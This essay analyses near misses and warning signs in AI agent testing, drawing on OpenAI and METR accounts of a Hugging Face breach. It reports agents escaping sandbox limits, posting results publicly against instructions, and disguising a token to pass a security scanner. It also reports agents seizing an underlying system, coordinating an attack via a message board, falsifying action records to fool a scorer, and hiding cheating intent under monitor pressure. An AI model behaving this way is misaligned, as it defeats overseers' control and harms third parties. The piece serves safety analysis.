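Warning signs look obvious once people know what followed. OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Judging whether staff should have stopped the tests in May or June would also require knowing how many other tests showed similar signs and ended without an incident.

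Some evidence suggests that such signs are fairly common. The internal coding monitor that IT Brief UK described raised many moderate alerts but none at its highest level, although many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. METR's investigation did not cover the signs before 26 June or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that turned out better. Staff were testing an internal model that was built to work for long periods and had disproved a mathematical conjecture. The user told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it got around the limits of its test environment and posted them on a public website. In another task, it disguised a password-like token to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, and added a monitor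 that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. After restoring limited access, the company saw no serious circumvention for several weeks.

This does not show that the signs were harmless, because OpenAI acted on them, or that the new safeguards prevented a disaster, because there might not have been one anyway. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that other tests had led to the Hugging Face breach. A period without reported problems is reassuring only if someone is monitoring everywhere problems could occur.

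Warning signs may be worth acting on even if most lead to nothing. Suppose agents get unapproved internet access in 200 tests a year, and one of those tests leads to a break-in. The sign has a positive predictive value of 0.5%. If pausing a test costs $20,000, pausing all 200 would cost $4 million for each break-in prevented, which a large developer might gladly pay. But if the company paused 20,000 tests a year because of minor network alerts, it would spend $400 million, and staff would soon ignore the rule to pause.

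OpenAI has the records to estimate these numbers for its own tests. It could define a sign, such as one agent leaving a message for another, and have reviewers who don't know which tests ended badly find every test that showed it. The company reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Because it expanded that system after learning what the agents had done, the system's performance on unfamiliar incidents and its false alarms on harmless tests would be better evidence.

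### Near misses that teach

A near miss in a hospital may make people more careful, but in AI training it can make the next error more likely. If an agent breaks a rule, completes its task and receives a reward, training strengthens the behaviour that led to it.

OpenAI found examples of this. One agent had to set the time on a social media post but couldn't do so through the website. It took control of the underlying system, changed the time there and received a positive reward. Similarly, the agents that set up the July message board came from a model that had trained while the earlier board was available. OpenAI deleted the old messages when it rebuilt the store, but that did not undo what the model had learned.

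The May and June incidents may therefore have helped cause the July breach, as well as being signs of it. This strengthens the case for acting on near misses during training, even when the immediate damage is trivial.

### When a signal stops working

Penalising a model for misbehaviour can remove the sign that revealed the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intent but still often cheated. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have overstated the improvement.

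People respond to targets in similar ways. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, as Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006. Industrial companies can also report fewer lost-time injuries without making work safer, because an injury doesn't count if the worker returns the next day to a desk job.

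Retract-and-reorder counts would be easy to distort if hospitals tied bonuses to them. A clinician who noticed a wrong-patient order could wait 11 minutes before cancelling it, or ask a colleague to cancel it, and the query would miss it. The count would fall, and patients would be exposed to the wrong orders for longer.

The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to manipulate an automated scorer that did not exist. They believed it would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in altering that record, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The falsifications METR noticed were small, obvious tests. The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries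 to avoid training its models on their written reasoning.

Training against known errors can sometimes make an agent safer. After OpenAI paused its long-running model, it built tests from the observed failures and found that improving the model's results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in use. This may have worked because such tests can score what an agent does, whereas the penalty in Baker and colleagues' experiment depended on what the model wrote about its actions. A developer that trains on one measure should keep another out of training and use it to check the result.

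### Agents that break rules on purpose

The common-cause hypothesis comes from the study of accidents, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted deliberately. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

There is a good argument that deliberate rule-breaking undermines the hypothesis. A doctor who opens the wrong chart by accident cannot time the mistake for when nobody is checking. Which of her errors do harm is largely a matter of luck, so the harmless ones are a fair guide to the rest. But an agent that knows it is breaking a rule could wait until it expects nobody to notice. Its visible near misses would then mostly be cases where it misjudged the risk of being caught, and they could reveal little about what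 it does when it judges that risk correctly.

In the Hugging Face case, however, the harmless incidents in May and the attack in July had much in common. Both involved tasks that agents could not complete as intended, great persistence, and a way to contact other agents. METR had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, and they classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. METR did not check these classifications in detail. Still, someone who had understood in May why agents were looking elsewhere for missing files would have understood much of why they acted as they did in July.

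These agents were also quite open about their plans. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. Near misses can therefore be informative even when they are intentional. They become misleading when an agent's decision to break a rule depends on whether someone is watching or on how much it stands to gain. That is one reason to grade deception separately from overreach, as METR does in its list of incidents.

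Developers can test for this dependence by giving agents the same tasks under different conditions. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs when it knows that a monitor is reading its transcript, and in 2% when it has reason to think that nobody is, its near misses in monitored work are probably a fair guide to its behaviour in unmonitored work. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 5%, developers could infer almost nothing about unmonitored sessions from a low count in monitored ones. The comparison fails if the agent recognises both conditions as a test, which is harder to rule out for more capable agents.
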